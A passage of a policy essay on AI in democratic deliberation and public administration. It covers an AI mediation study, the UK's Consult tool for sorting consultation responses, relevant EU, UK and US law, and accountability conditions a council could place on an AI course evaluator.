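The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member also wrote statements as a human mediator, with a bonus for beating the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals. Their statements were shorter, but people agreed more with the machine's even after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

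Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues subtracted the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other, and this gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person doing so in every five discussions. The gap didn't grow in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, but it seemed to grow when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

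The minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The data can't show whether this change was an improvement, because participants heard no expert evidence and the machine doesn't check facts. The questions and data are public, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), so outsiders can check the analysis.

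Critics have mostly questioned the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives people a secondary role. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that participants may have trusted the machine because they mistook its designers' choices for objectivity. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* calls for guarantees of minority influence in every deliberation, because a good average can hide groups in which the minority had no influence.

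The objection to consensus seems the most serious for the council. If the council asked the machine what its courses should achieve, residents might warmly endorse "helping people into good, lasting jobs". Councillors who care about wages and those who care about the hardest to employ could both agree with that, but it wouldn't settle which course to fund. The machine does leave the final choice to real people, which is worth copying. A council that relied only on predicted votes, or on predictions of what each resident would endorse on reflection, would lose this.

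### How the UK government reads its consultations

Governments already use AI for the more limited task of sorting what the public tells them. The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million on analysing the responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The government's Consult tool finds the main themes in the responses, officials check and refine those themes, and the tool then sorts each response by theme. Early tests suggested that this would cost 400 times less than existing methods.

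The first live test of Consult was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that the tool sorted over 2,000 responses to six questions and experts reviewed the responses by hand. The tool's F1 score was 0.76. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers accepted with the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. For example, if the tool and the reviewers each assign 1,000 labels and 760 match, F1 is 0.76.

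The differences had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. This is reassuring about common concerns but provides little evidence about rare ones, and a consultation is partly meant to find problems that few people know about. Suppose 600 people mention safety and 20 mention a problem with treating scars. If the tool misses 15 of those 20 because they describe the problem in unusual words, the ranking barely changes, because scars would have been near the bottom anyway.

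Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds per response. That is long enough to read a short paragraph and check its labels, but probably not to read a page of argument. If reviewers saw the tool's labels first, they may also have agreed with them more than they otherwise would have.

Government teams must join a waiting list to use Consult until a full rollout planned for 2027, according to *Consult* (2026). English councils have tested a similar tool, PlanAI, on responses to local development plans. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) concludes that PlanAI is useful but doesn't replace planning officers' expertise.

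Someone whose response the tool misfiled is unlikely to find out. The main formal remedy is to ask a court to review the decision, since English courts require public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously, but going to court to correct a label is very expensive. The government could instead email respondents the themes it had recorded for them and let them object. Their corrections could also be used to test the tool.

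### What the law requires

Data protection law mostly protects individuals from automated decisions about them. With some exceptions, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made by a computer alone. Binns notes that they can also demand an account of the logic behind such a decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so an institution can't always avoid the rule by calling a score advice.

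The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems. The UK's more permissive Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions, as long as people can find out about them, contest them and have a human intervene. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

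These rules would help an applicant whom an evaluator rejected for the bookkeeping course. They would do much less for residents if a low score closed the course, because that decision is about a programme rather than an individual. General public law covers some of these cases. English courts, for example, object when a public body applies a rule so rigidly that it won't consider exceptions, so a purely automatic pass mark could be risky for the council.

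### Conditions a council could meet

The council should choose the outcome itself, by public vote, before anyone knows which courses would win under each definition. If it wants to count both earnings and help for the hardest to employ, it should also vote on how much each matters. An evaluator can inform this vote by showing how different weights would change the ranking of past courses, but letting a model set the weights would hide a political choice in a technical parameter.

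The council should then publish the method in a form residents can use. Abiri suggests a plain rulebook, a log of changes and a short letter explaining each important decision. If a score triggers a decision, the council should also publish how stable that score is. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 times, with the same prompt worded differently each time, and a course falls below the pass mark of 60 in 12 of those runs. The result then depends largely on the wording, and the decision should go back to the councillors.

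The council could give the opposition or a residents' group a small budget to commission a rival evaluation. This would be more useful if the rival evaluators could collect new evidence, such as interviews with people who dropped out, or question whether the council chose the right comparison group. Just running another company's model on the same files would be a weak check. When the two evaluations disagree, both sets of evaluators should explain whether they differ about the facts or about what matters, since councillors can settle only disagreements about what matters by voting.

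Anyone affected by a decision should be able to challenge it, including applicants, employers and the training provider. The person who hears the challenge needs the power to change the result and enough time to read the file. Abiri adds that a successful challenge should correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. If one provider shows that the evaluator counted part-time work as unemployment, the council should rescore every course with graduates in part-time work, whether or not its provider complained.

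Finally, the council's permission to use the evaluator should expire, perhaps after three years. The model, the job market and residents' priorities will all have changed by then. Lazar points out that people must be able to withdraw authorization, just as they can withdraw consent, and they can hardly do that if nobody asks them again. Renewal should require a vote and a new comparison of the evaluator's judgments with actual results. A council too busy to check its evaluator would then lose permission to use it, which is safer than letting the council keep using it unchecked.
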